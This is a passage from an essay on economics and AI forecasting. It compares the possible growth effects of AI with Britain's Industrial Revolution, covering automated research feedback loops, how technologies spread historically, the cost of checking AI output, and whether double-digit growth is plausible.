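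Ideas also get harder to find. Even for computer chips, which have a high r, Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. The exponent β already accounts for this, and on the less favorable estimates the loop slows down.

A slowing loop can still produce rapid progress if the stock of chips keeps growing. With β = 0.857, software growth would eventually settle at 2.3 times the growth rate of computing power. If computing power doubled every year, software would double about every five months. With human researchers, the same exponents mean that software would grow at only 0.7 times the growth rate of the research staff. Assuming that experiments keep up, automated research can therefore matter even if r is below one.

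Outside computing, tests often take a long time. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science: Early Insights*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, and almost half used it every day. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25 percent said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck moves to later stages, such as testing and checking. Saving seven hours in a 40-hour week would let a scientist do about 21 percent more, but it would not shorten an experiment that takes a month. The survey relies on the scientists' own estimates, and a longer backlog could also mean that AI supplies more poor ideas.

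Suppose a new drug takes three years of thinking and design and seven years of laboratory work and trials. If AI did the thinking and design instantly, the drug would arrive in seven years instead of ten, and drug development would be only 43 percent faster. More generally, Aghion, Jones and Jones argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that essential steps in producing ideas can prevent explosive growth if they are hard to improve, even when AI automates the other steps. The same is true of ordinary production.

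AI could speed up progress even where tests remain slow. If it chose better drug candidates, so that two in ten passed their trials instead of one, the number of new drugs would double even if each trial took as long as before. Companies could also run more trials at once, and simulations might replace some. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a century of technological progress in less than a decade. Their main reason is that human research effort grows less than 5 percent a year, while they estimate that the total thinking done by AI is growing over 500 times as fast as the total done by people. But they expect much smaller gains in particle physics and drug development than in mathematics and computer science. A century of progress in ten years is therefore more believable for fields that can test ideas on computers than for technology as a whole.

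AI research is also a small part of the economy, so doing it faster adds little to output directly. It raises output mainly when people use the resulting models. If AI earned 1 percent of national income, doubling the efficiency of its software would add about 0.7 percent to output. If AI earned 10 percent, the same doubling would add about 7 percent. If efficiency doubled every month and AI's share stayed at 1 percent, the gains would add about 9 percent a year, but the price of AI would fall, which might reduce its share.

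Patel replies that progress in AI research spreads widely because learning methods are general. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve machine translation, but it also worked for writing and images. They first developed reasoning models on mathematics and simple programming problems. His examples are evidence that this progress affects a wide range of work done with text, images and code. But a hospital or a building firm still has to fit a better model in with staff, equipment and rules that AI researchers do not control.

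### Patel's and Erdil's forecasts

Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In his November 13 essay, he predicts AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030. He cites the figures from METR and Anthropic, but says progress in mathematics changed his mind most. In 2024, the best models could barely solve problems from a high school competition. About a month before he wrote the essay, an AI system took 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions that each carry a million-dollar reward.

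On November 27, Patel published a conversation between Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the 2023 paper on explosive growth and now works as a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. According to Patel's introduction to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil sees about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

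Erdil doubts that better software alone could keep the feedback loop going. In the scenario he questions, the supply of chips and real-world data stays roughly fixed, but AI uses both more and more efficiently until it makes ten years of progress in perhaps six months. He thinks the evidence is too weak to call that likely. He still expects rapid progress, and predicts that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, a large online game store, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. In the 2025 interview with Patel, he and Besiroglu expected artificial general intelligence to take another three decades. Full automation is a slightly different milestone, but his timeline seems to have shortened by about 15 years.

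Patel expects automated research to compress about six years of progress, as much as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6, into one year. In the equation, with λ = 0.6, a sudden twentyfold increase in research effort would make growth six times as fast. This speedup could happen when AI replaced the human researchers, whether or not the loop then accelerated by itself. With β = 0.857, growth would gradually fall back to its old rate, but only after software efficiency had doubled ten times, a thousandfold increase. Those doublings would take about four years instead of ten.

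So Patel could be right about a burst of progress even if software research has fairly poor returns, provided that experiments increase twentyfold along with research work. Twenty times the work with the same number of experiments would multiply growth by only about 2.5. Erdil's doubts about a fixed supply of chips concern this condition, and Anthropic redacted the evidence that might settle the question. METR's doubling is closer to 2.5 than to six, but it comes from a company where people still lead most of the research.

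AI increasingly contributes to its own improvement, which is a reason to expect a faster and more abrupt transition than Britain's, where human inventors had to devise every better machine tool. The evidence for such a speedup is fairly strong for AI software, moderate for other research that needs only computers, and weak for economy-wide growth of 30 percent a year.

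## How machinery spread from Britain and how AI spreads now

However quickly AI improves, it raises output only where people use it well. Machinery spread from Britain in three stages. First, manufacturers abroad needed access to a machine or to instructions for building one. Then someone had to set the machine up and run it. Finally, owners had to learn to organize work around it to use it productively. Access to AI spread almost everywhere within days, so how soon AI affects growth depends mostly on the last two stages.

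### Britain's ban on exporting machines

Parliament banned the export of machines for making stockings in 1696, and by the 1780s it had extended the ban to cotton, iron and steel machinery. A notice in The Gazette, the government's official journal, threatened penalties for loading such a machine onto a ship bound for a foreign port. The ban also covered parts, models and plans. Skilled artisans could not legally emigrate until 1824.

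In August 1843 William Gladstone, the minister responsible for trade, asked Parliament to lift the ban on exporting machinery because the ban did not work. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, he said that smugglers shipped machines in pieces. If customs officers seized some of the pieces, the owners could buy them back for a nominal sum, because hardly anyone else wanted part of a machine, and then export them. Foreign manufacturers who depended on smuggled machines had paid about 50 percent more for them than British manufacturers did. Once Belgian workshops made machines of similar quality, the difference fell to between 20 and 30 percent.

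Britain's ban on exporting machinery hardly affected the price of cloth. Gladstone calculated that freight and import duties would use up most of the saving from buying British machines, so lifting the ban would make machines only 5 to 10 percent cheaper for foreigners. His opponents estimated that machinery accounted for at most 5 percent of the value of the finished goods. The ban therefore added only a quarter to a half of one percent to foreign costs.

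Gladstone chose his figures to help pass a bill. But *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977), a history based on the trade ministry's records, also concludes that the restrictions became contradictory and unenforceable. In another debate, recorded in Hansard's *Exportation of machinery*, a member complained that skilled machine makers were emigrating to build abroad the machines they could not export.

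### A dictionary for Japan

Japan's experience shows that access to machines was not the main obstacle to the spread of industry, because industry did not spread quickly there once machines were easy to get. American visitors demonstrated a working locomotive and a telegraph in Japan in 1854, and the country opened to trade in 1858. Manufactured goods still made up only about a quarter of its exports in 1883, but their share rose to around 60 percent over the next 13 years.

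Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025) argue in *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution* that Japanese entrepreneurs were finally able to read how the machines worked. They searched library catalogs in 33 languages and found that in 1870, 84 percent of all technical books were in English, French, German or Italian. Only 71 were in Arabic. Ishikawa Masatatsu, who founded Japan's first cotton mill, worked from an English book on spinning that a translator in Nagasaki first had to spend a year translating into Dutch, a language Ishikawa knew.

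Translating directly into Japanese was hard because the language had no words for things like steam engines, and translators might have invented different words for the same thing. The government published English–Japanese dictionaries in 1862 and 1871, and its translators built new words from familiar Chinese characters, such as "electric message" for telegraph. At least 74 percent of the people who translated technical books between 1870 and 1885 worked for the government. Translators had produced 8 such books by 1860 and 608 by 1900.

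Juhász and colleagues tested whether the books mattered by comparing the wording of each industry's technical manuals with the wording of British patents from 1780 to 1852. A close match, as in textiles, meant that the industry had a lot to learn from British inventions, while charcoal makers had little to learn. If access to written knowledge helped, industries with a close match should have grown faster in Japan, but only after the translations appeared. After they appeared, an industry whose match was one standard deviation closer had annual export growth 12 percentage points higher and annual productivity growth 1.2 points higher. Such industries had no such advantage in Japan before 1890, or in other poor countries without technical books.

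This is good evidence that written knowledge mattered, though it does not completely isolate the effect of the books. Japan was also building schools and universities, and industries close to British technology may have gained the most from those as well. Juhász and colleagues describe readable technical knowledge as necessary but not sufficient for industrialization.

### French mills that had to be replaced

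French cotton spinners had machines and people who could run them, but still took decades to use the machines well. For *Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth* (2020), Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer collected survey records of individual French plants from around 1800 and the 1840s. The new spinning machines needed factories, and nobody yet knew how best to design one. The study compares cotton spinning with metalworks and paper mills, which had operated as plants for centuries and could fit new equipment into their existing organization.

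Productivity in mechanized cotton spinning rose 82 percent between 1806 and 1840, or about 1.8 percent a year, after the mills had installed the machines. It also rose 68 percent in metalworking and 33 percent in papermaking, so reorganization can't explain the whole gain in cotton. But most of the gain in cotton came from the worst mills closing and better ones opening, while in metalworking and papermaking good and bad plants alike improved.

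Early mill owners chose the number of floors and the floor plan almost at random, and later owners settled on similar designs. Newer mills were also more productive, even after allowing for their newer machines. If the main difficulty had been learning to run the machines, the older mills should have been more productive, because their workers had more practice. An owner with a badly designed building could not easily change it, and much of the improvement came only when other people built better mills.

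### How long countries waited

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated that countries adopted technologies an average of 45 years after their invention, based on 15 technologies in 166 countries.

Records of first use are rare, so Comin and Hobijn inferred adoption dates from how use grew later. In their model, the use of a technology grows quickly at first and then more slowly, so a country where growth is still slowing sharply must have started recently. An earlier draft, Comin and Hobijn (2008), applies this method to steam and motor ships, first patented in the United States in 1788. It estimates that the United States adopted them in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959. In the draft, the delay between invention and adoption shrank by 4.3 years for each decade later that a technology was invented. This trend was almost the same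 before and after 1950, so the delay was shrinking long before computers.

*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo) extended the estimates to 31 technologies and found an average lag of 41 years. The table gives some of the results. Intensity is how much a country uses a technology after adopting it, adjusted for income.

| Technology | Invented | Average lag, years | Average intensity of use (advanced economies = 100) |
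|---|---|---|---|
| Spinning machines | 1779 | 117 | 86 |
| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 | 74 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 | 28 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 | 46 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 50 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 44 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 | 135 |

The internet reached countries about eight times as fast as electricity did, but countries differed just as much in how heavily they used it. Comin and Mestieri found in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* that non-Western countries used technologies 47 percent as intensively as Western countries did.

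The 4G figures look like an exception because they measure access rather than use, counting everyone who lives within reach of a 4G network. The shortest lags are also somewhat misleading, because the data end in 2023 and leave out any country that adopts 4G later. Lags have shortened, but mostly in the time before first use.

### Who uses AI in 2026

If the trend in Fink and colleagues' data held, a technology invented in 2022 would take about eight years to reach a typical country. ChatGPT, released that November, had users in nearly every country within days, according to the *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* by WIPO, a United Nations agency. People already had the phones, computers and internet connections they needed to use it.

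Regular use has spread less evenly. Microsoft (2026) estimates that 27.5 percent of working-age people in the Global North, roughly the richer countries, used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 15.4 percent in the Global South. The gap had widened to 12.1 percentage points from 10.6 in the second half of 2025, when the shares were 24.7 and 14.1 percent, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026). Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) estimates that 17.8 percent of working-age people used it worldwide. The United Arab Emirates led with 70.1 percent, while the United States, home to the leading laboratories, ranked 21st with 31.3 percent. American adoption had stalled by September, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026).

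These figures are probably too low. As Digital Today explains, Microsoft adjusts usage data from its own products for market shares and internet access, a method that may miss people who use AI only on their phones. The World Bank's *Making AI work* reports over 3 billion monthly users, about three times as many as Microsoft's percentage implies. In an American survey by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, 55 percent of adults under 65 said they used generative AI in August 2025. By any of these counts, AI has spread much faster than electricity or the telephone did.

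Firms are further behind. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, found that 20 percent of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5 percent a year earlier. Across the rich countries of the OECD, large firms are more than twice as likely as firms overall to use AI, according to Gibson (2026), in *AI adoption accelerates, but major gaps between businesses and generations*.

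Hours of use are a better guide to productivity than the number of users. Bick, Blandin and Deming found that American workers used generative AI for 5.7 percent of their working hours in August 2025, up from 4.1 percent nine months earlier. They estimated that it saved 1.6 percent of all working time. If workers had turned all of that time into extra output, AI would have added about 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth since ChatGPT's release, as much as Crafts estimates for electricity between 1899 and 1929. But workers may overestimate the time they save, and may not spend it on more work. The figures predate the agents of 2026, which can work on their own for hours, so use is probably heavier now.

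### Chips, languages and local data

A country can use AI without having its own advanced chips, since a firm in Nairobi can rent a model that runs in Virginia. But it needs its own chips to run AI on a large scale without a foreign supplier's permission. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, though it has changed the rules several times. Smugglers have evaded these controls, as others evaded Britain's. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024.

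Chip controls probably matter more than Britain's machinery ban did. Belgian mechanics could build a good spinning machine in their own workshops within a few years, but only a few companies can make the best chips. Chips also make up a much larger share of the cost of a data center than machinery did of the cost of cloth, accounting for $35 billion of the $50 billion in debt behind Anthropic's expansion. At that ratio, paying 25 percent more for chips raises the cost of a data center by about 17 percent, whereas the machinery ban raised the cost of cloth by half a percent at most. Open-weight models weaken the effect of the controls, since anyone can run them on whatever chips they have.

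Language is becoming less of a barrier. AI use has grown rapidly in Asia, with the largest gains in South Korea, Thailand and Japan, and Microsoft attributes this partly to models' improving performance in Asian languages. In nineteenth-century Japan, government translators took several decades to produce some 600 technical books. An AI model can translate a manual in minutes and then answer a mechanic's questions about it, so the obstacle that Juhász and colleagues identified has almost disappeared for anyone who has a good internet connection and reads a widely written language.

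Only 12 percent of Africans had access to a 5G network in 2023, compared with 74 percent of Europeans, according to WIPO. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* also identifies weak electricity supply, skills and management as obstacles. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* argues that countries have to adapt imported AI tools to local data and institutions. A model may contain a lot of information about growing maize but none about the soil in a particular district or what traders there paid last week, and someone has to collect this local information before the model's advice is very useful.

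### The case for decades

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for a slow transition. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the spread of those products. They expect the full economic effects to take decades because, although methods can improve in months, spread depends on how fast people, organizations and institutions change. They also warn against measuring spread by the number of users, since that counts someone who asks a chatbot one question a week the same as someone who has rebuilt a business around AI.

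Their main historical example comes from the economist Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), which describes how American factories adopted electricity. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion down to every machine. At first, owners who switched to electricity often just replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts, which saved little. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, build lighter single-story factories and stop one machine without stopping the rest.

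Electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of factory power in 1899, 17 years after Thomas Edison opened his first power stations, and about half by 1920. In the 1920s, annual productivity growth in manufacturing rose by about five percentage points, and David attributed roughly half of that increase to electric motors. Factory owners had waited to switch partly because their old factories still worked and rebuilding them was expensive, much as French owners had been stuck with badly planned mills.

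The political scientist Jeffrey Ding reaches a similar timetable from the history of great powers. In a 2022 interview with Stanford HAI, *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal about the U.S.-China Race*, he says that a cheaper way of making wrought iron, developed in Britain in the late 1700s, had its main effect on growth only from about 1815, when precision machining and iron machinery were spreading. The United States later overtook countries with better science because it trained far more mechanical engineers and used machine tools in many industries. Since the major advances behind today's AI date from the 2010s, Ding suggests that their effect may not show up in national productivity until the 2050s, four decades later.

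These histories are strong evidence that productive use lags behind invention, but weaker evidence that the lag will be forty years for AI. Crafts found that the lag has been getting shorter, and Ding gave the four-decade estimate in January 2022, before ChatGPT. Ding also says that countries were held back by a shortage of engineers who could fit a general technology to a particular industry, which is a kind of work AI may be able to do.

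### The cost of checking

Even a well-organized firm may have to check what AI produces. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, calls this extra work a "verification tax". Unlike a spreadsheet, which does arithmetic correctly every time, an AI model can produce a convincing legal brief that cites cases that don't exist. The New York law firm Sullivan & Cromwell discovered that it had filed such a brief. The gain from AI is therefore the time it saves on the draft minus the time spent checking it.

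Suppose a report takes ten hours to write without AI. With AI, giving instructions takes one hour. If checking the output takes two more, the job takes three hours. If the checker has to reconstruct all the reasoning and needs eleven hours, the job takes twelve, two more than without AI.

Frey cites evidence of both outcomes. An AI assistant raised the productivity of customer support workers by about 14 percent on average, in standardized work where a bad answer is easy to spot. In a METR trial using tools from early 2025, experienced programmers working on their own software took 19 percent longer with AI, partly because they had to review and correct its code. That result probably no longer describes programming, given the speedup METR has since found at Anthropic, but the need to check AI's output still slows work where mistakes are harder to find.

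The tax also falls as AI becomes more reliable, but sooner for some jobs than others. If checking a document costs $100 and an undetected mistake costs $10,000, checking is worthwhile until fewer than one document in a hundred contains a mistake. If a mistake costs $1 million, checking is worthwhile until the error rate falls below one in ten thousand. Firms could therefore stop checking routine correspondence years before they stop checking large payments or drug doses.

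### Can AI do the adapting?

Narayanan and Kapoor's timetable depends on people doing most of the reorganizing. If AI could redesign a firm's procedures, rewrite its software and train its staff, the delay might be much shorter. Old software is a good test of this possibility, because many firms run on programs so large and poorly documented that replacing them used to take years.

In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner described how Claude converted Bun, his tool for running JavaScript programs, to another programming language. With one engineer supervising, Claude converted about 535,000 lines of code in 11 days. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), from the newsletter Engineer's Codex, reported that GitHub had rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of code in about three and a half months. One engineer, backed by a team, did most of the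 work and estimated that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two. The AI cost about $120,000, or 15 cents a line.

These projects show that AI can already do some of the adaptation that used to delay new technology. But a rewritten program is unusually easy to check, because the old program shows what the new one should do. Engineers can run both on the same inputs and compare the results automatically. Each check takes almost no effort, so AI can keep correcting its work until the results match.

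Many other organizations have similar work. A bank moving its accounts to a new system can run the old one alongside it for a few months and compare every balance, and an insurer can do the same with premiums. In such cases, adaptation that once took years might take months. The projects are much weaker evidence about changes with no correct result to compare against. If a bank wants AI to redesign how it decides on loans, its past decisions are a poor guide because some were mistakes, and it will not know for years which new loans go bad.

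Narayanan and Kapoor describe a case where the automatic check itself failed. The medical software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in use it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting what doctors already suspected. More capable AI might catch such an error sooner, but hospitals would still have to follow real patients to find out whether a new tool worked.

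An economy can also get around slow reorganization if new firms replace old ones, as happened with the French mills. A new accounting firm could build its procedures around AI from the start, where the law allows, and would not need a new kind of building as a cotton spinner did. If such firms began with 1 percent of a market and doubled their share every year, they would have more than half of it after six years. Clients may not switch that fast, but in office work replacement could take years instead of the decades it took in France. New hospitals, factories and power stations would still need land, equipment and trained staff.

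AI has become available and come into first use much faster than British machinery did, which is firm evidence that it will begin to affect most economies sooner. But organizations still need to reorganize and check AI's results, which is a reason to expect a slower transition than AI's abilities alone would suggest. The evidence for this delay is fairly strong for hospitals and factories but weak for software, where AI now does much of the adapting itself.

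## England in 1700 and the rich economies of 2026 as starting points

The rich economies now adopting AI have grown about 2 percent a year per person for generations, while England in 1700 had hardly grown for centuries. This weakens the argument that because the growth rate once rose fifteenfold, it could now rise tenfold. A tenfold rise from 2 percent is a far bigger change than a tenfold rise from almost nothing.

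### The same multiple from a different base

Clancy puts British growth in income per person at 0.07 percent a year for 1252–1652, a rate at which income doubles in about 990 years. At the 1.02 percent of 1850–1913, it doubles in 68 years. This fifteenfold increase in the growth rate was only 0.95 percentage points. Going from 2 percent today to 20 percent would be a rise of 18 points, 19 times as large as Britain's.

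| Growth a year | Doubling time | Income after 15 years (today = 1) | Income after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70 years | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 2% | 35 years | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 4.7% | 15 years | 2 | 4 |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 4.2 | 17 |
| 16.6% | 4.5 years | 10 | 100 |
| 20% | 3.8 years | 15 | 237 |

The fifteenfold ratio is also sensitive to errors in the data, because its denominator is close to zero. Growth of 0.07 percent a year adds up to only 32 percent over four centuries, and historians have to reconstruct medieval incomes from scattered records. If income in 1652 was 15 percent higher than they estimate, early growth was about 0.1 percent a year and the ratio falls to ten. If it was 15 percent lower, early growth was about 0.03 percent and the ratio rises to 35. In both cases, the increase in the growth rate stays between 0.9 and 1.0 percentage points.

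### Harvests, plagues and standard deviations

Clancy argues that single years of growth at ten times the long-run average were fairly common when the Industrial Revolution began, and are much rarer now. The long-run average was then 0.07 percent, so ten times that was only 0.7 percent, and a good harvest could raise output by more. Today the average is 2 percent, and rich economies almost never grow by 20 percent in a year. Ireland reported growth of about 25 percent in 2015, but mainly because multinational companies had moved assets onto their Irish books. If someone in 1700 had heard that growth would one day average 1 percent, many individual years would already have exceeded that rate, whereas nobody in a rich country today has similar experience of 20 percent growth.

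Clancy then measures Britain's acceleration against the standard deviation of growth, which describes how far growth in a typical year strays from its average. The calculation works like this:

equivalent growth today = current growth + (Britain's increase ÷ standard deviation then) × standard deviation now

Suppose the standard deviation was 5 points in preindustrial England and is 2 points in a rich economy today. Britain's increase of 0.95 points was then 0.19 standard deviations. An increase of 0.19 standard deviations today would be 0.38 points, which would raise growth from 2 to about 2.4 percent. Clancy's own estimate for the leading economies is about 2.8 percent, which is faster than today but far less than ten times as fast.

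This method is weak because growth in old England varied mainly with weather, disease and war, which are poor evidence of how much a new technology can raise growth. The calculation counts even the Black Death as volatility. Modern stability also distorts the result. If governments became better at preventing recessions and the standard deviation fell from 2 points to 1, the equivalent growth rate in the example would drop from 2.4 to 2.2 percent, even though nothing about AI had changed.

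The result also depends on whether we look at single years or longer periods. In preindustrial England, a bad harvest cut income one year and a normal one restored it the next, so average growth over several decades varied very little. Recessions today often do lasting damage. Suppose that every swing in preindustrial England reversed within a year and that no modern swing does. Over 50 years, the standard deviation of average growth would be 5 ÷ 50, or 0.1 points, in preindustrial England and 2 ÷ √50, or 0.28 points, today. Britain's increase would then be 9.5 standard deviations, and an increase of 9.5 standard deviations today would take growth to 4.7 percent. This exaggerates the contrast, because plagues had longer effects than harvests, but it shows that 2.8 percent is not a natural limit for a comparable acceleration.

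Long records for several countries suggest that growth improved after the eighteenth century mainly because economies shrank less often and less severely. Faster growth in good years contributed less. An economy that grows 4 percent in half its years and shrinks 4 percent in the rest has roughly zero average growth. If it shrinks in only one year out of four, it grows about 2 percent a year on average. Rich economies have already made most of this gain. If one grows 2.5 percent in nine years out of ten and shrinks 2 percent in the tenth, eliminating recessions would add less than half a point to its average growth. To raise growth substantially, AI would have to make good years much better than any so far.

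Clancy's comparison is a strong objection to carrying the fifteenfold ratio forward, but a poor guide to how fast growth could become. To judge that, *Explosive growth from substitution* proposes identifying the mechanism behind the earlier acceleration and asking whether it operates today. Britain came to need less land, and AI might reduce the need for labor. How much growth would follow depends on how completely AI removes that need, not on how volatile medieval harvests were.

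### A one-time escape from stagnation

Other forecasters extrapolate a trend instead of a ratio. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer argued that for most of history the world economy's growth rate had risen in proportion to the economy's size. In such an economy each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the trend had continued, growth would have become infinite early in the twenty-first century.

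Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, looked for a long trend of accelerating growth in several datasets and found very little support for it. Growth clearly rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but a one-time transition fits the evidence at least as well. Most of the older figures are extremely unreliable. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC come from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

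Better records for the centuries just before industrialization show no steady acceleration either. Dutch and British incomes rose in bursts lasting a few decades and then stopped growing. Before 1800 neither country was much richer than the most developed parts of Italy and China had been centuries earlier.

A reader of Garfinkel's post fairly objected that growth has risen continuously, instead of jumping once, since about 1500, the one period with reliable data. Halperin's *Macrohistory in Six Facts* puts growth at about 0.1 percent a year around 1750, 1 percent around 1870 and 2 percent in modern times. But American output per person has grown at a steady 2 percent for about 150 years, while people adopted running water, electricity, cars, computers and the web. A long transition to steady growth fits this record better than a sudden jump or endless acceleration, and the demographic transition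 helps explain why the acceleration stopped.

Some people who doubt Kremer's trend still expect explosive growth. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* suggests that a good replacement for the trend would probably still show a fair chance of explosive growth this century. Robin Hanson, who treats farming and industry as separate jumps in growth, extrapolated in 2000 that the next jump could make the economy double in days or weeks. Because there have been so few past jumps, almost any figure for the next one would be a guess.

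Halperin thinks forecasts depend largely on whether people start from the last 150 years of steady growth or from the much longer history of acceleration. Garfinkel's work makes the longer history a less persuasive starting point. His work doesn't rule out another jump in growth, since Britain's came after centuries of stagnation, but the case for one has to rest on what AI can do.

### How rich in fifteen years?

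In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) suggest first asking how much richer people will be in 15 years, then calculating the growth rate. Becoming twice as rich in that time sounds like a large gain, but it takes growth of only 4.7 percent a year. Growth of 16.6 percent a year would make people ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. Moll and Imas suspect that most people would predict much lower growth if they started by estimating future income levels.

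Growth is also unlikely to jump overnight, and each slow year at the start raises the growth rate needed later to reach a given income. If growth stayed at 2 percent for the first five years, it would have to average 25 percent over the next ten to make people ten times as rich by the end of the 15 years, but only 6 percent to make them twice as rich.

The exercise is useful, although people can also misjudge which income levels are plausible. China's output per person rose more than tenfold between 1980 and 2010, which few people in 1980 would have believed. China achieved this partly by adopting techniques that richer countries already used, and a country at the technological frontier would need AI to supply equally large improvements.

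Moll and Imas consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and call 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline, though they stress that the uncertainty is enormous. They are responding to much bolder statements. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that AI could raise growth to something like 10 to 15 percent a year, and Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the company, has advised people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s.

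Moll and Imas also concede that standard growth theory does not limit growth to single digits, and that even an undergraduate textbook model can produce an AI-driven growth explosion. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (Cunningham 2025) lists a simulation by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which full automation within 20 years raises growth to 18 percent a year and lowers wages by about 85 percent. In Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth in the *GATE* model can exceed 20 percent once AI does 30 percent of all tasks, but exceeding 30 percent growth requires AI to do 50 to 70 percent of tasks.

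This is a good reply to the claim that double-digit growth is impossible in principle. Whether such growth happens soon depends on whether real economies behave like the models, and rich economies have some features that would help it and others that would hinder it.

### What a rich economy already has

An eighteenth-century mill owner usually had to buy machinery with his own money or that of partners and relatives. From 1720 to 1825, the Bubble Act restricted forming companies with tradable shares. AI companies can raise tens of billions of dollars before they have the revenue to match. According to a study summarized in Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, the AI sector's productivity would have to rise by about 170 percent to justify the industry's investment plans. The study puts the gain in national output by 2030 at between 5 and 58 percentage points. The newsletter treats 5 points as the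 most useful benchmark because the higher figures assume further productivity booms. Since investors can be wrong, the study is better evidence of what they expect than of what will happen.

A mill needed its own water wheel or steam engine, whereas an office today gets power from the grid and can rent AI through an internet connection it already has. Around 1700 most English people could not sign their names, while nearly two in five American adults over 25 now have a college degree. Kelly and colleagues found that literacy explained almost nothing about where the textile industry grew. Education may matter more for AI, because people need to read and judge what a model writes.

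In 1700, England had the Royal Society and a few paid scholars. The United States now spends more than 3 percent of its output on research and development, so existing laboratories can test a new battery material that an AI system proposes.

All this should help AI spread and start affecting growth sooner. It is weaker evidence that growth will peak at a high rate, because rich countries have had power grids, stock markets and universities for over a century and have still grown only about 2 percent a year.

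Rich economies may have a bigger advantage in their mix of work. In 1759 farming and industry together employed 71 percent of British workers, and raising their output usually meant improving tools, animals or land. Much of the work in a rich economy is handling information, and AI can do some of that as soon as a firm decides to use it.

### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Moll and Imas list five assumptions that must all hold for growth to reach double digits soon. The first is fast automation across the whole economy. The weak-links formula, with an elasticity of one half, gives a rough estimate of how much would have to be automated. Doubling output requires an unlimited supply of the tasks that earn 29 percent of income if all displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, or 50 percent if none do. For a tenfold increase in output, the range is 68 to 90 percent.

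Reaching such a share soon would be hard in an economy with large service industries. *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates how fast an economy could expand using today's production methods. It finds that the United States has too many services and consumer goods, and too little mining and heavy manufacturing, to grow at the maximum rate. Changing that mix would take several years.

The law also reserves some work for people. American rules require at least two pilots on an airliner, however good the autopilot. European data protection law restricts fully automated decisions about people, such as refusing a loan. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 similarly required steam vehicles on public roads to have a crew of at least three, one of whom walked ahead with a red flag. Parliament lifted such restrictions on light motor vehicles in 1896.

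Such laws can hold back whole industries, but their effect on total growth depends on how much work they cover. If they reserved tasks earning 10 percent of income and AI made everything else unlimited, output could still rise at least tenfold. If they covered half the economy, output might only double. Governments might also relax the laws as growth elsewhere made them more expensive to keep. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) notes that slow organizational and political change could limit the gains however capable AI becomes.

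The second assumption is that people keep spending heavily on the things AI automates. If these make up 30 percent of spending and their output grows 50 percent a year, they add 15 percentage points to annual economic growth. If they become so cheap that their share falls to 5 percent, the same output growth adds only 2.5 points. Moll and Imas name several kinds of spending that could take their place, including messy jobs, scarce physical inputs and "relational goods", which people value partly because a person provides them.

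Third, someone has to buy the output and firms have to invest to produce it. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* quotes the writer Martin Ford, who argues that a mass-market economy must decline once automation goes far enough, because workers are also the customers. Suppose a company replaces $100 million of wages with $40 million of AI. The $60 million it saves becomes lower prices or higher profits, and demand holds up if customers or shareholders spend that money or invest it in new equipment. Demand could fall if rich owners save most of their income and firms see no reason to invest. Governments could prevent much of this by taxing the owners and paying the displaced workers, so Ford's conclusion depends as much on policy as on technology.

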